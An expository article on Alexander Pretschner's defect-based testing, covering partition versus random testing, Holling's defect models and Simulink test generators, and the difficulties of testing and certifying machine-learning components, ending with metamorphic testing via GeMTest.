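# Alexander Pretschner's Defect-Based Testing and Its Application to Machine Learning

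## What makes a test good

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Almost every program accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to choose. One way to choose is defect-based testing, in which engineers write down the mistakes they expect in a certain kind of software, then look for inputs that would expose them. The computer scientist Alexander Pretschner developed this idea with his students and co-authors. Other researchers, above all Amit Sahu and Carmen Cârlan, have since applied it to machine learning, where part of the software learns its behaviour from data.

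Pretschner holds the chair of Software and Systems Engineering at the Technical University of Munich. Since 2016 he has also been a scientific director of fortiss, the Bavarian state's research institute for software-intensive systems, and since 2019 the speaker of its scientific board, according to fortiss' *Profile Scientific Directorate*.

### Faults and failures

A *test case*, or test, consists of an input, the expected output, and the conditions under which the program runs. The expected output comes from a *specification*, a description of what the system should do. The *test oracle* is whatever determines whether the actual output is right, such as a stored value, a rule in the code or a person looking at a screen.

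Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but a programmer writes "more than 50" in the code. The wrong comparison is a *fault*, a mistake in a program or other artefact that can cause wrong behaviour. If a customer spends exactly 50 euros and is charged for delivery, that is a *failure*, an observed difference between actual and expected behaviour. For an order of 80 euros, the same faulty line gives the correct result. Running a test can therefore reveal only failures, and somebody then has to trace each one back to its fault. The term *defect* covers both faults and failures.

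Even a program that only adds two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 quintillion. Testers can run only a tiny fraction of them, so they need a way to tell a good selection from a bad one.

### From actual faults to potential ones

Since the 1970s, textbooks have defined a good test as one that finds a fault. Dominik Holling (2016), in *Defect-based Quality Assurance with Defect Models*, a dissertation that Pretschner supervised, quotes a standard textbook's claim that any other test is useless. Pretschner and Gregor (2023), in *Understanding Integration Testing*, an essay mostly about testing without a written specification, grant that this definition makes intuitive sense to a manager. But a perfect program contains no faults, so by this definition no test of it could be good. Its owner would still want to test it, because they would have no other way of gaining confidence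 in it.

The same problem arises with ordinary, imperfect programs. On the textbook view, the 50-euro order is a good test until the programmer corrects the comparison and useless afterwards, even though it is the test to repeat whenever someone changes the delivery code. The textbook standard also can't help anyone choose tests, because whether a test finds a fault becomes clear only after it has run.

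Pretschner's first correction is that a good test should target a *potential* fault, so a test that passes also has some value. Holling connects this with Morell's 1990 argument that every correct run of a program is evidence that certain faults are absent. For example, if the 50-euro order gets free delivery, the programmer did not write "more than 50".

*Defect-based testing* (Pretschner, 2017) defines a good test case as one that "reveals potential defects with good cost-effectiveness". Because anyone can imagine an endless number of potential faults, Pretschner also considers cost and risk. Some faults do far more harm than others, and some tests are expensive to run or hard to debug. Holling's list of costs covers writing the test, executing it, locating the fault and removing it.

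This definition gives no unit for measuring either of its two parts. Holling calls it too abstract to apply directly, and he concedes that cost-effectiveness can only be seen once companies use a method in real projects. The definition still implies that any method for choosing tests should give some reason to expect those tests to reveal failures, and that the testing should be cost-effective.

### Random tests against chosen ones

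Random testing is the baseline for other methods. Picking inputs at random takes almost no effort, so a method that takes more effort has to do better. Early experiments suggested that this is difficult. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, recount how Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with systematic division of the inputs in 1984 and found that systematic division had only a marginal advantage.

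Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, explained why. They studied *partition testing*, in which the tester divides all inputs into blocks and takes at least one test from each. In their model the blocks do not overlap. Let θ be the share of all inputs that cause a failure. If a tester draws *n* inputs at random, each with equal probability and with replacement, the chance of hitting at least one failing input is

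$$P_{random} = 1 - (1 - \theta)^n$$

If the tester instead draws *nᵢ* inputs from each block *i*, and a share θᵢ of that block fails, the chance is

$$P_{partition} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \theta_i)^{n_i}$$

The result depends entirely on how the failing inputs fall into the blocks. Take a program with 100 possible inputs, 8 of which fail, and a budget of two tests:

| How the tester picks two inputs | Where the 8 failing inputs lie | Chance of seeing a failure |
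|---|---|---|
| Both at random from all 100 | Anywhere | 1 − 0.92² = 15.4% |
| One from each of two blocks of 50 | 4 in each block | 1 − 0.92² = 15.4% |
| One from each of two blocks of 50 | All in one block | 8/50 = 16% |
| One from a block of 1, one from a block of 99 | All in the larger block | 8/99 = 8.1% |
| One from a block of 8, one from a block of 92 | Exactly the block of 8 | 100% |

Partition testing can be better than, as good as, or worse than random testing. It does worse if, for example, the blocks contain 1 and 99 inputs and the single input cannot fail, because half the tests are then used on that input. If a block contains exactly the failing inputs, one test from it is enough to find a failure.

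Testers don't know the failing inputs in advance, but even a rough suspicion can help. Suppose a tester suspects 8 inputs and makes them a block. If all the failures lie among the other 92, the chance of finding a failure drops to 8.7%, about half that of random testing. If one of the 8 fails and the other seven failures lie elsewhere, the chance is 19.2%, which is better than random testing. The suspicion helps as long as the suspected block has a higher failure rate than the inputs as a whole.

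So blocks help when testers base them on expected failures. Holling calls such an expectation a *fault hypothesis* and finds one in several techniques that testers already trust. In *limit testing*, testers try values at the edges of a permitted range because programmers often confuse "more than" with "at least". A limit test of the delivery rule would include an order of exactly 50 euros. Holling describes the evidence for limit testing as at least anecdotal.

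The comparison should also account for time. The table gives both methods two tests, but a random tester could run more inputs in the time it takes to work out the blocks. Twenty random tests of the same program would find a failure with a probability of 81%. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* raises this problem for tools that analyse a program before testing it, since more analysis can make each test more effective but the whole process less efficient.

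### Doubts about code coverage

Many development teams choose tests by *code coverage*, the share of a program's statements, branches or paths that the tests execute. Coverage is easy to measure, tools can generate tests for it automatically, and some development standards require it. Pretschner nevertheless argues against using it to select tests, writing in a talk abstract in *Model-Based Security Testing* that coverage used in this way "usually does not correlate with failure detection".

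Pretschner bases his argument on Weyuker and Jeng. Choosing tests by coverage is a kind of partition testing. All inputs that follow the same path through the code form a block, and the tester picks inputs from each block. These blocks follow the structure of the program, and there is no general reason for failures to cluster in particular blocks. In the shop example, an order of 80 euros and one of 20 together execute both branches of the delivery rule. This gives the rule complete branch coverage, but both tests pass despite the fault.

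This argument shows that coverage *can* do worse than chance, not that it usually does. Holling cites a review by Inozemtseva and Holmes which, including their own experiment, counts five studies that found a correlation between coverage and a test suite's effectiveness, two that found none and five that were inconclusive. These results support doubt about coverage, but hardly the unqualified "usually does not" in Pretschner's abstract. Holling says only that the matter remains disputed. He also points out that Weyuker and Jeng's model rests on debatable assumptions, including that a test suite's quality is its chance of provoking at least one failure.

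In the same abstract, Pretschner questions partition testing itself when testers have no reason to think some blocks are more failure-prone than others. Chen and Yu proved, however, that if the number of tests in each block is proportional to the block's size, partition testing is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures lie. They also proved that no other allocation offers this guarantee for every program. The gain is modest, though. Chen and colleagues report an experiment with planted errors in which an especially even version of the method improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. Coverage criteria do not normally allocate tests proportionally, since one test per path satisfies them however many inputs follow that path.

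### Different methods find different faults

Weyuker and Jeng's measure treats all failures alike. Pretschner had reason to think that this loses something important. In 2008, while at ETH Zurich, he worked with Ciupa, Meyer and others on *Finding Faults*, a study of which *kinds* of fault different methods find. It compared automated random tests, manual tests and users' bug reports, mainly on EiffelBase, a widely used library for the programming language Eiffel.

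Eiffel suits such a comparison because its programmers write *contracts* into their code, conditions that must hold before and after each routine runs. The contracts serve as both specification and oracle. The AutoTest tool generated random inputs, discarded those that broke a routine's entry conditions, and reported a failure when a later condition failed or the program raised an exception. The contract itself can also be faulty, for example if a deposit routine works only for positive amounts but its contract does not require them.

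AutoTest found 165 faults in 39 classes of the library, 103 (62%) in contracts and 62 in the implementation. The 28 usable bug reports that users filed between 2005 and 2007 showed almost the reverse, with 10 faults in contracts and 18 (64%) in the implementation. Users reported four infinite loops and AutoTest none, because it does not count a test that never finishes as a failure. When the researchers ran AutoTest on only the classes that users had reported faults in, it found 268 faults, but 183 of them came from operating-system signals and input/output errors and may not be faults in the library. It found only 4 of the 25 user-reported faults that it could process.

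For the manual tests, 13 computer science students had two hours to find faults in three classes, two of which the researchers had written and seeded with faults. The students found 14 faults in total. AutoTest found 9 of those and 2 others. Ciupa and colleagues describe this as almost all of the faults that humans detected, which overstates 9 out of 14, especially as more than 60% of the students found three of the five that the tool missed. Still, they sensibly advise running the tool first, since it needs only computing time, and having people look for the remaining faults.

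Users had given all but one of their reports medium or high priority, so the faults that AutoTest missed were ones that somebody cared about. A simple count would have ignored this and put the tool far ahead of the users, which is a good argument for including harm and cost in the definition of a good test.

The study also used a small fault hypothesis, since AutoTest mixed extreme values, such as the largest possible integer, into its random inputs. Earlier experiments had shown that this found more faults than purely random inputs without adding running time. About 30% of the 165 faults concerned missing references or extreme numbers in contracts. However, no user had reported a fault of this kind, so a hypothesis can help find many faults that trouble few people in practice.

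The numbers are small, and the testers were students. One person sorted all the faults into categories, and the researchers never applied all three methods to the same code. The finding that the methods complement each other is better supported than any of the percentages.

### Tests that look for information

In *What Is a Good Test Case?* (2003), written before Pretschner's definition, software testing researcher Cem Kaner describes a test as a question put to the program to gain information. He judges a test by what somebody needs to know, rather than by whether it finds defects. A manager may want to decide if a product is ready to ship. A support team may want a safe way for customers to work around a known problem, and will be happiest with a test that passes.

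Pretschner's definition can account for part of this. If a good test only has to target a potential fault, a pass is informative too, and the manager is largely asking which serious faults might remain. Pretschner and Gregor say explicitly that testing aims to provide confidence as well as reveal faults. The support team's test is harder to fit under the definition, because its value lies in finding something that works, and describing it as a search for a potential fault in the workaround seems strained.

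More commonly, engineers derive tests from requirements. Pretschner and Gregor acknowledge that such tests usually target nothing more specific than "requirement incorrectly implemented", but argue that the tests can still be good if the engineer ranks the requirements by importance. The tests then concentrate on uses that probably matter, where a wrong implementation would do the most damage, which makes them cost-effective.

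A drawback of this answer is that almost any test now targets a potential fault of some sort, so cost-effectiveness is nearly all that separates good tests from bad ones. What the tester gains also changes, because a fault hypothesis raises the chance of seeing a failure at all, which testing the most important uses may not do. Holling makes a similar point about tests that follow how often people use each feature. These tests don't necessarily reduce the number of faults by much, but they catch severe ones in the features people use most, so the system fails less often in the field.

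## Defect models and the tools built on them

To use a suspicion about likely mistakes, a tester has to turn it into particular inputs. In *A generic fault model for quality assurance*, Pretschner, Holling and colleagues (2013) expressed such suspicions mathematically. They describe a class of defects as a transformation that turns correct programs into incorrect ones, a division of the inputs into blocks, or both.

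Holling extended this work in his dissertation and distinguished two kinds of *defect model*. A *fault model* describes the mistake in the program and the inputs that expose it. A *failure model* describes only the inputs, for cases where testers know how to provoke a failure but not what causes it. The 2013 paper uses "fault model" for both.

### The formal model

Let *b* be a program and *s* its specification. For an input *i*, ⟦*b*⟧(*i*) is the set of outputs that the program can produce, and ⟦*s*⟧(*i*) is the set of outputs that the specification permits. The program is correct if it handles every input that the specification covers, written dom(*s*), and produces only permitted outputs. The *failure domain* φ is the set of inputs on which it goes wrong:

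$$\varphi(b, s) = \{\, i \in dom(s) : [\![b]\!](i) \not\subseteq [\![s]\!](i) \,\}$$

Now let *K* be a class of defects, such as division by zero. The transformation α*ₖ* takes a correct program and its specification and returns a faulty version with one defect of this class. A fault model consists of α*ₖ* and the failure domain that results from it:

$$\varphi_K(b, s) = \varphi(\alpha_K(b, s), s)$$

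A failure model has only the set φ*ₖ*, without the transformation.

Suppose the online shop calculates the average price of the items that a customer kept from an order of 1 to 100 items. If the customer sent everything back, the result should be 0. A correct program is:

```
if ordered == returned: return 0
return paid / (ordered - returned)
```

For division by zero, α*ₖ* deletes the first line. The remaining line fails whenever the numbers of items ordered and returned are equal, so φ*ₖ* contains all orders that customers returned in full. One such test is an order of three items with three returned, for which the program should return 0. Of the 5,150 possible combinations of items ordered and returned, 100 lie in the failure domain. Ten random picks have about an 18% chance of hitting at least one of these, whereas a single pick from φ*ₖ* always hits one.

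A tester who cannot see the code could arrive at the same test through a failure model, by suspecting that full returns cause failures. If the test fails, this tester still has to search for the cause, while a tester using the fault model already knows to look for a missing check.

No algorithm can compute α*ₖ* and φ*ₖ* exactly for every program, so tools use approximations, written with a tilde. An approximation can include changes that look like faults but have no effect, such as changing "==" to "<=" in the shop's program, where nobody can return more items than they ordered. It can also leave out real faults. For example, a transformation that only deletes checks misses programs that never had a check because their programmers didn't think a zero was possible.

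*Mutation testing* already uses such transformations to plant small faults in a program and check whether an existing set of tests detects them. Pretschner and colleagues use planted faults to derive the tests themselves. In the shop's delivery rule, for example, α*ₖ* inserts the wrong comparison, and the failure domain, an order of exactly 50 euros, supplies the test. A tool that checks real code instead assumes that a programmer has already made the change by accident, looks for the pattern it would leave, and searches for an input that exposes it.

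Limit testing, or boundary-value testing, is a failure model that selects the smallest and largest values of each block. For 32-bit integers divided into the blocks "up to 0", "1 to 100" and "101 and above", Holling lists six tests: −2,147,483,648, 0, 1, 100, 101 and 2,147,483,647.

He fits many other techniques into the same scheme, from broken logic gates to checklists for code reviews. This is less of an achievement than it seems, because he places no restriction on how well the approximate failure domain must match the real one. Almost any way of choosing inputs therefore qualifies as a failure model. What separates good models from bad ones is his condition for effectiveness, which follows Weyuker and Jeng:

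$$\frac{|\varphi_K|}{|D|} \ll \frac{|\tilde{\varphi}_K \cap \varphi_K|}{|\tilde{\varphi}_K|}$$

*D* is the set of all inputs the program accepts, and the vertical bars give the size of a set. The left side is the failure rate among all inputs, and the right side is the failure rate among the inputs the model selects. In the shop example, these are 1.9% and 100% if the check is missing, and both are zero if it is present. Holling therefore judges a model across a whole domain, such as engine controllers, by whether it clearly beats random testing on most programs that people realistically write in that domain. The result depends on which mistakes those people tend to make.

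### Asking engineers what goes wrong

Holling collects these mistakes through interviews, using a method he named DELICLA, for "defect elicitation and classification". Participants spend half an hour preparing answers to seven questions, such as what often goes wrong and what faults newcomers introduce, then half an hour in the interview. He preferred this to searching bug databases because developers report many defects to each other directly. Since people are reluctant to discuss their own mistakes, the interviewer uses first names, guarantees anonymity and avoids sitting face to face. Afterwards he labels each defect in the recordings and classifies it as technical or process-related.

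The field study consisted of 43 interviews in four settings: 24 at a supplier of embedded software, mainly for cars, 3 in a department of a German car manufacturer, 6 in a website project and 10 in a railway company's monitoring project. It yielded 14 technical and 14 process-related defects that at least two people in the same setting mentioned. The supplier's engineers often named signals outside their specified range, wrongly scaled numbers and wrong initial values. In the website and railway projects, a common problem was untested exception handling, the code that deals with unexpected situations.

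Incomplete specifications and incompatible interfaces came up in all four settings. Both arise during planning, and a company can do more about them by changing its processes than by generating tests. Many of the companies also thought that, for some technical defects, changing their processes would cost less than defect models.

Engineers estimated that about 20% of their tests already targeted known defects. The dissertation's introduction presents this as a finding of the whole field study, but the detailed results report it only for the website project, which had six interviews. It is better read as one team's estimate than as an industry-wide figure.

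Holling designed the method, conducted the interviews and evaluated the results himself, and he acknowledges that his many follow-up questions at the supplier may have influenced the answers. Managers already knew most of the defects. Those at the supplier valued learning how frequent the defects were and having them in writing, which helped the managers justify spending on particular defects.

### Three test generators

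The next step is to describe some of these defects formally and build a tool that generates tests for them. Holling (2014) points out in *A Fault Model Framework for Quality Assurance* that every such tool takes initial effort and may suit only one domain, test level or application. He and his co-authors built three, all for Matlab Simulink, a program in which engineers design control software for cars, aircraft and medical devices by connecting blocks in a diagram.

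| Tool | What it tests | Systems in the evaluation | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8Cage | Single units | About 30 units from three vehicle control systems | About 5.5 to 7.5 minutes, plus usually a few seconds to find an input |
| OUTFIT | Two connected components | Three parts of a hybrid car's engine control | 19 to 94 minutes |
| Controller Tester | Complete control systems | Six training controllers, a motor controller, and a pump controller in two configurations | 3 to 28 minutes |

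**8Cage** looks for errors that are not visible in Simulink diagrams, especially errors in how the processor stores numbers. For example, an 8-bit signed integer ranges from −128 to 127. Because it cannot store +128, the code that Simulink generates for an absolute value returns −128 for an input of −128, and a later block that relies on a positive number receives a negative one. Simulink can protect blocks against such overflows, but this uses processing time, so engineers often leave it off. Companies tend to discover the errors late, in an analysis of the finished system that takes about two days of computing and three days of manual work.

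8Cage first searches the diagram for risky patterns, such as an absolute-value block without overflow protection. It then translates the unit into C and applies *symbolic execution* with the tool KLEE. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions under which the program reaches a certain point, and uses a solver to look for input values that meet them. If the solver finds such values, 8Cage runs them in Simulink as a test. The engineer then gets a failing test, while simpler checkers only give a warning.

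In the evaluation, 8Cage found several overflows and underflows, which the developers confirmed as real faults. One could switch a hybrid car's electric engine control into its fault mode and possibly stop it working. Ten repetitions gave essentially the same failing inputs. (Holling's summary counts 29 units and his detailed account 32.)

8Cage found no other kind of fault in these systems. Holling had to plant a fault himself to try out its model for state charts, which are diagrams of a system's operating modes, and he concedes that planted faults may be unrealistic. KLEE also cannot handle floating-point numbers, which ruled out most of one system. Because 8Cage tests each unit alone, it can report failures for inputs that never occur in the complete system.

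**OUTFIT** tests two components, A and B, where A passes its output to B, and looks for functions that one has and the other lacks. In a case that Holling describes, engineers had added a third operating mode to a system but forgotten to add it to one component, and the system failed whenever it switched to that mode. OUTFIT uses KLEE to generate tests that execute as much of A as possible, then runs them on A and B together. If part of B never runs, either that part is superfluous or A lacks the function that should trigger it. OUTFIT then repeats this in the other direction, and an engineer inspects the gaps in coverage. A second failure model covers errors in A that should put the whole system into a safe mode.

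Pretschner's doubts about coverage apply less here, because a gap in coverage is itself a symptom of the suspected defect. But the evaluation gives little evidence that the idea works. OUTFIT found one suspicious gap, in a component that calculates electric currents, but nothing was missing or superfluous there, and the gap arose because the tests had not triggered a plausibility check. For the largest component, KLEE failed in five of ten runs to find any inputs to A that would produce what B's tests required. Holling nevertheless calls OUTFIT effective, noting that the car's software had already passed its tests and was in use. That may explain why there was little to find, but the evaluation doesn't show whether OUTFIT would detect such defects where they exist.

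**Controller Tester** searches for the worst behaviour of a controller, software that steers a physical process towards a desired value, as a thermostat does with an oven. It extends a method by Matinnejad and colleagues. In its basic failure model, the desired value jumps from one level to another halfway through a simulation. By default, the tool divides all possible pairs of levels into 100 regions and simulates ten random pairs from each. It scores every simulation on qualities such as how far the controller overshoots and how long it takes to respond. Each score serves as a *fitness function*, a measure of how close a test comes to exposing a failure. A heat map shows the engineer where the controller performs worst. Other failure models vary the desired value in waves or disturb the process from outside, as opening the oven door would.

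Holling compared the results with tests by three engineers who knew the systems. On the training controllers, the tool found a worse worst case than the engineers did 92.5% of the time, and in three of the six it exposed excessive overshoot that their tests had missed. The engineers had suggested only a handful of jumps for each controller, while the tool ran 1,000 simulations, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of running many more tests. In the motor and pump controllers, both in commercial use, neither the tool nor the engineers found a violated requirement. Changing the number of regions barely affected how consistent the results were. This fits Weyuker and Jeng's analysis, since nobody knew in advance which regions were likely to fail.

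### How the tools recognise a failure

According to Holling, none of the three tools needs a system-specific oracle, because they check generic requirements such as the absence of a crash. Testers therefore don't have to write down the expected output for thousands of generated tests, which would take far longer than generating them.

The claim holds best for 8Cage's fault models, where an error message from Simulink is enough. But 8Cage's check of signal ranges needs the permitted range of each signal. OUTFIT can recognise only crashes on its own, and a person has to decide what a gap in coverage means. Controller Tester's scores apply to any controller, but the acceptable limits come from each system's requirements. For instance, the pump may overshoot by 35%, but most of the training controllers may overshoot by only 5%.

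Generic requirements also restrict what the tools can find. Holling asked the developers of the systems in the 8Cage evaluation what other faults they had discovered, and they named functions that did the wrong thing because of a mistake in the specification or the code. 8Cage had found none of these because it is not designed to detect them.

### Keeping defect models useful

Once a tool exists, Holling wants companies to check whether it targets the right defects and detects them reliably. He expects each model to become less useful over time, because engineers who keep seeing the same fault in their reports learn to avoid it. A change of programming language can make a model useless at once. He therefore recommends repeating the interviews and holding some in early prototype projects, where the typical mistakes with a new technology first appear. When he wrote the dissertation, no company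 had tried this upkeep.

### Defects that nobody anticipated

One objection is that all this effort goes into defects that somebody has already thought of. Holling accepts that the method will not find new and unrelated defects until someone has described them. He replies that nobody can list every possible fault before testing, and that such a list would make testing unnecessary. He offers the method as an addition to other forms of quality assurance, meant to catch recurring mistakes early and cheaply so that experts have more time for unusual ones.

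This is a reasonable division of labour, provided that a company keeps up the other methods and does not take a clean report from 8Cage as a sign of general quality. The objection also applies to some models more than others. 8Cage's fault models require someone to know the exact block settings that lead to an overflow. Controller Tester only requires someone to know what bad control looks like, and it can then expose failures from programming mistakes that nobody imagined, but the engineer has to find the fault after the test fails.

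The method's value also depends on choosing the right defect models. The interviews help with this, but the dissertation does not show that the whole method is worth using. Holling measured whether the tools find defects, how long they take and whether repeated runs agree, but not whether they are cost-effective. Holling also claimed in 2014 that fault models are better than random testing at detecting faults. None of the three evaluations checks this claim by running random tests without a defect model on the same systems.

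The results may not carry over to other kinds of software either. Symbolic execution works comparatively well on embedded code, where safety guidelines rule out many complications. It works much less well on the text strings and complex objects in business software, and Holling found that building test generators for such systems was mostly infeasible. Without a generated test to prove that a fault is real, a defect model can only produce warnings, some of them false.

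## Testing when the correct behaviour cannot be written down

Holling's tools look for overflows, missing functions and poor control, and in each case an engineer can say what the software should have done. Developers often turn to machine learning because they can't say in general terms what the software should do. Pretschner discussed this problem in texts for the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), whose board he chaired from 2019 to 2026, according to bidt's profile *Prof. Dr. Alexander Pretschner*. The fullest of these texts is *Why AI & Ethics?*, a series of short lectures for a teaching module on ethics. It is undated, but he must have written it in 2021, because he says that an arrest from 2020 happened the previous year.

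### A target that nobody can state precisely

For Pretschner, software computes functions, which assign an output to each input. A cruise control brakes or accelerates depending on the distance to the car ahead, and a programmer can write down the steps. Recognising pedestrians in camera images is much harder to describe, because the rules would have to cover people carrying umbrellas or shopping bags, pushing bicycles, using wheelchairs, or wearing chicken costumes at carnival. Developers instead collect many pictures, label each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and let a learning algorithm build a model that can also classify new ones.

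Pretschner treats correctness as a relation between actual behaviour and target behaviour. He thinks software in cars, aircraft, trains and medicine works very well on the whole, because engineers there know what tends to go wrong and have standards and certification to prevent it. An important part of this is checking the system against a precise description of its target behaviour. They have no such description for a learned component, and if they could write one, they would write an ordinary program instead. He concludes that testers need new methods that examine the training data as well as the learned structure.

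Developers lack a general rule here, but anyone can look at a single photograph and say whether it shows a pedestrian. A person can therefore serve as the test oracle, one picture at a time, though this is slow and expensive. For medical diagnoses, even a human oracle is doubtful because, as Pretschner notes, the doctor who supplies the "right" answer may be wrong.

Developers could also set a numerical target, such as the maximum share of pedestrians that a system may miss. Pretschner's comparisons with human error seem to support this approach. He thinks people demand much more from machines than from each other, and cites an estimate that 5% of outpatient diagnoses in the United States are wrong. But an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 1% of the test pictures show rain, and the system misses half of the pedestrians in those pictures but only 2% in the others. Overall it misses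 about 2.5%, which may look acceptable.

### Flaws in the training data

A system may fail in the rain because its developers took their pictures in fine weather. Pretschner lists several ways in which training data can be wrong or incomplete:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | Incorrect laboratory values |
| Wrong outputs | Incorrect diagnoses |
| A relevant factor is missing | Data on stomach ulcers that leave out the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, so that stress may look like the cause |
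| The outputs are missing | Street pictures that nobody has labelled |
| Too few examples | Rare diseases |
| Unrepresentative examples | Early face recognition, which developers trained mainly on white faces and which did poorly on black ones |

Some of these flaws are hard to repair. People have to label the pictures, because a machine that could do so reliably would already have solved the problem, and people make mistakes. Machine learning can help identify irrelevant data, but it cannot determine whether relevant data are missing. Pretschner writes that developers are responsible for using good enough data but usually cannot establish whether they have.

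The list resembles the common mistakes that Holling collected from engineers. Testers could use it in the same way, although Pretschner does not suggest this in the lectures. A shortage of rainy pictures, for instance, is a reason to test in rain. In the example above, a randomly chosen picture of a pedestrian reveals a failure about 2.5% of the time, and a rainy one does so 50% of the time.

The flaws are also why training data can't simply replace a specification. Even accurate data may contain patterns that a system's owners must not use. If the data link a nationality with accidents, for instance, the system will learn that link. Pretschner points out that deleting the nationality does not always help, because other characteristics may correlate with it.

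Pretschner's explanation of how learning works fits nearest-neighbour methods, but not neural networks, which are the usual choice for recognising pedestrians. He describes a system that finds the training pictures most similar to a new picture and adopts the label that most of them have. For a numerical output, such as the setting of a valve, it takes their average. Training a neural network instead adjusts a large set of numbers, and the network calculates its answer from them without using any stored picture.

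The difference matters to a tester because, with a nearest-neighbour method, one could look up the training pictures behind a wrong answer and check their labels, whereas a network provides no such list. Describing a network as looking up similar pictures is also hard to reconcile with Pretschner's remark that changing a single pixel will normally be enough to trick the machine, since one pixel would rarely change which pictures are the most similar. However, his warning about rare cases applies to neural networks too.

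### Certifying software that keeps changing

Pretschner discussed certification in a talk in Brussels on 24 March 2021, when the European Union was preparing its rules for AI. The talk, which bidt published as *Engineering responsibility*, was mainly about ethics. He argued that it makes little sense to certify a single finished product, because updates keep changing it. Machine learning gives developers more reasons to update, because they collect newer data and find out which data matter, and because the world that the data describe changes. He said certifiers should therefore examine how a company develops its software, and could also certify whole organisations, as they do under the quality standard ISO 9000.

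This is a good argument against a certificate that never expires. It is a weaker argument against testing each version before release, since a company can freeze a version for as long as the tests take. The tests may need revision too, because even a small change to the software can make old ones obsolete, as fortiss points out in *Automation and integration as the key to efficient safety*, an interview with Pretschner's co-author Tiziano Munaro. Certifying the process instead of the product does not remove the original difficulty, because the process still has to include some comparison of the system with its target. Pretschner himself considers that comparison important to the success of certification in cars and aircraft.

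Certifiers were still working on this several years later. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria and its research partners, describes practical certification schemes for AI as scarce. In November 2025 a working group was still developing ARP6983, a standard for certifying AI in aviation, according to the programme of the Innovative Air Mobility Symposium (2025). A German project with 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros has until February 2028 to develop a uniform way of proving that AI in automated vehicles is safe, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*.

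In 2025, Pretschner returned to the problem of undefined correct behaviour, this time for AI that writes software. In his slides for *Will generative AI replace software engineers?*, he argues that engineers consciously choose what they intend, and that leaving these choices to an AI will probably produce incorrect or inadequate results. In a newspaper article that bidt summarises in *FAZ guest article on the role of AI in software development*, he asks how an AI is supposed to express what users want "ex nihilo", out of nothing. Engineers can't do that either, so they ask the users, and an AI system can do the same. But somebody has to supply the intention before anyone can test whether a program fulfils it.

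### Listing what must not go wrong

Testers may be able to describe some incorrect behaviour even when they cannot specify what a system should do. Pretschner and Gregor apply this idea to *integration testing*, in which testers connect several components and check whether they work together. A company may have specifications for each component and for the complete system, but it almost certainly has none for the combination of three or four components it has connected so far.

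Pretschner and Gregor therefore speak of a *hypothetical specification*. Let *J* be the set of connected components, *Iⱼ* the implementation of component *j*, and *H_J* the hypothetical specification for the combination. An integration test checks a sample of cases to see whether

$$\bigwedge_{j \in J} I_j \Rightarrow H_J$$

Together, the connected components should do only what *H_J* permits. In practice, *H_J* usually exists only as the tests, which reflect what the testers had in mind.

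But the faults that arise between components are often familiar. Two components may use different units, data formats, ranges of values or message frequencies, often because their specifications left the choice open and each team made its own. Both components can then pass all their individual tests, and neither is clearly to blame. Pretschner and Gregor propose to approximate *H_J* with a *negative specification*, a list of such faults that must be absent. An entry might be "absence of unit mismatch", which the tester has to interpret for the system at hand.

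One of their examples is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost because one component sent data in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. A pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the receiving component read each value as less than a quarter of its real size. A tester could have found the fault without knowing the spacecraft's correct path to Mars, by sending a known value across the connection and checking that it meant the same on both sides.

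Pretschner and Gregor would prefer engineers to use such lists during design, when they can still avoid the faults. They also suggest using the lists to write contracts like those in Eiffel. They think contracts have remained rare for sixty years probably because engineers lack guidance on how detailed to make them, and that specifying the absence of recurring faults would be a realistic level of detail.

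They concede that a checklist cannot guarantee that a system has no integration faults. Passing the checklist is also weak evidence that the system is useful, since two components can agree on every unit and format and still do the wrong thing together.

The essay deals with ordinary software, so applying negative specifications to learned components is an inference from it. Its closest example is a roadside system that uses cameras and other sensors to tell drivers what is around a corner. Even there, Pretschner and Gregor are interested in whether traffic as a whole is safe, which nobody can establish by testing the recognition alone.

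The inference is safest where a learned component meets the rest of the system. Suppose a camera delivers brightness as numbers from 0 to 255, but the developers trained the model on numbers from 0 to 1. The model will still return an answer, probably a wrong one, without any error message. A checklist can cover this mismatch of value ranges like any other.

Entries for the learned behaviour itself, such as "no missed pedestrians in rain", would have to come from suspicions about the data. Testers could look for violations without defining what a pedestrian looks like, but someone would still have to confirm that each picture contains one. Sahu and Cârlan's process is an attempt to organise the search for defects in learned components.

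### Comparing two answers

*Metamorphic testing* does not require anyone to know the right answer for any single input. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs fit together. Let *f* be the program or model, *x* an input and *T* the change. A *metamorphic relation* R describes how the two outputs should be related, and the test checks whether this holds:

$$R(f(x), f(T(x)))$$

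For a program that calculates sines, *T* can add 2π to the input, and *R* can require both outputs to be equal. If the program gives different results for 37 and 37 + 2π, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing the sine of 37.

Speth and Pretschner (2025), in *GeMTest*, present a free tool for writing and running such tests. It extends pytest, a widely used testing framework for the programming language Python, and works with any program that Python can call. One of their examples mirrors a traffic sign. Mirroring turns a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign, while a "no entry" sign stays the same. A test of a model that names signs in photographs could use this as follows:

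1. The tester supplies photographs of suitable signs and writes three short Python functions. One mirrors a photograph, one runs the model, and one compares the two answers.
2. GeMTest creates a separate test for every photograph, or for a sample if the tester sets a limit.
3. In each test, it mirrors the photograph and runs the model on both the original and the copy.
4. The comparison function accepts the answers if "keep right" and "keep left" have changed places, or if "no entry" has stayed the same.
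5. GeMTest reports which tests passed and failed, and the tester can inspect individual cases, including the images, on a web page.

The tester has to choose the photographs carefully. A mirrored speed limit sign, for example, is no longer a real traffic sign, so checking the relation on it is not useful. GeMTest lets testers filter out such inputs.

Now suppose that the original photograph shows a "keep right" sign. The model could give these answers, among others:

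| Answer for the original | Answer for the mirrored copy | Test result | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right | Keep left | Pass | Both |
| Keep right | Keep right | Fail | Only the first |
| Keep left | Keep left | Fail | Only the second |
| Keep left | Keep right | Pass | Neither |
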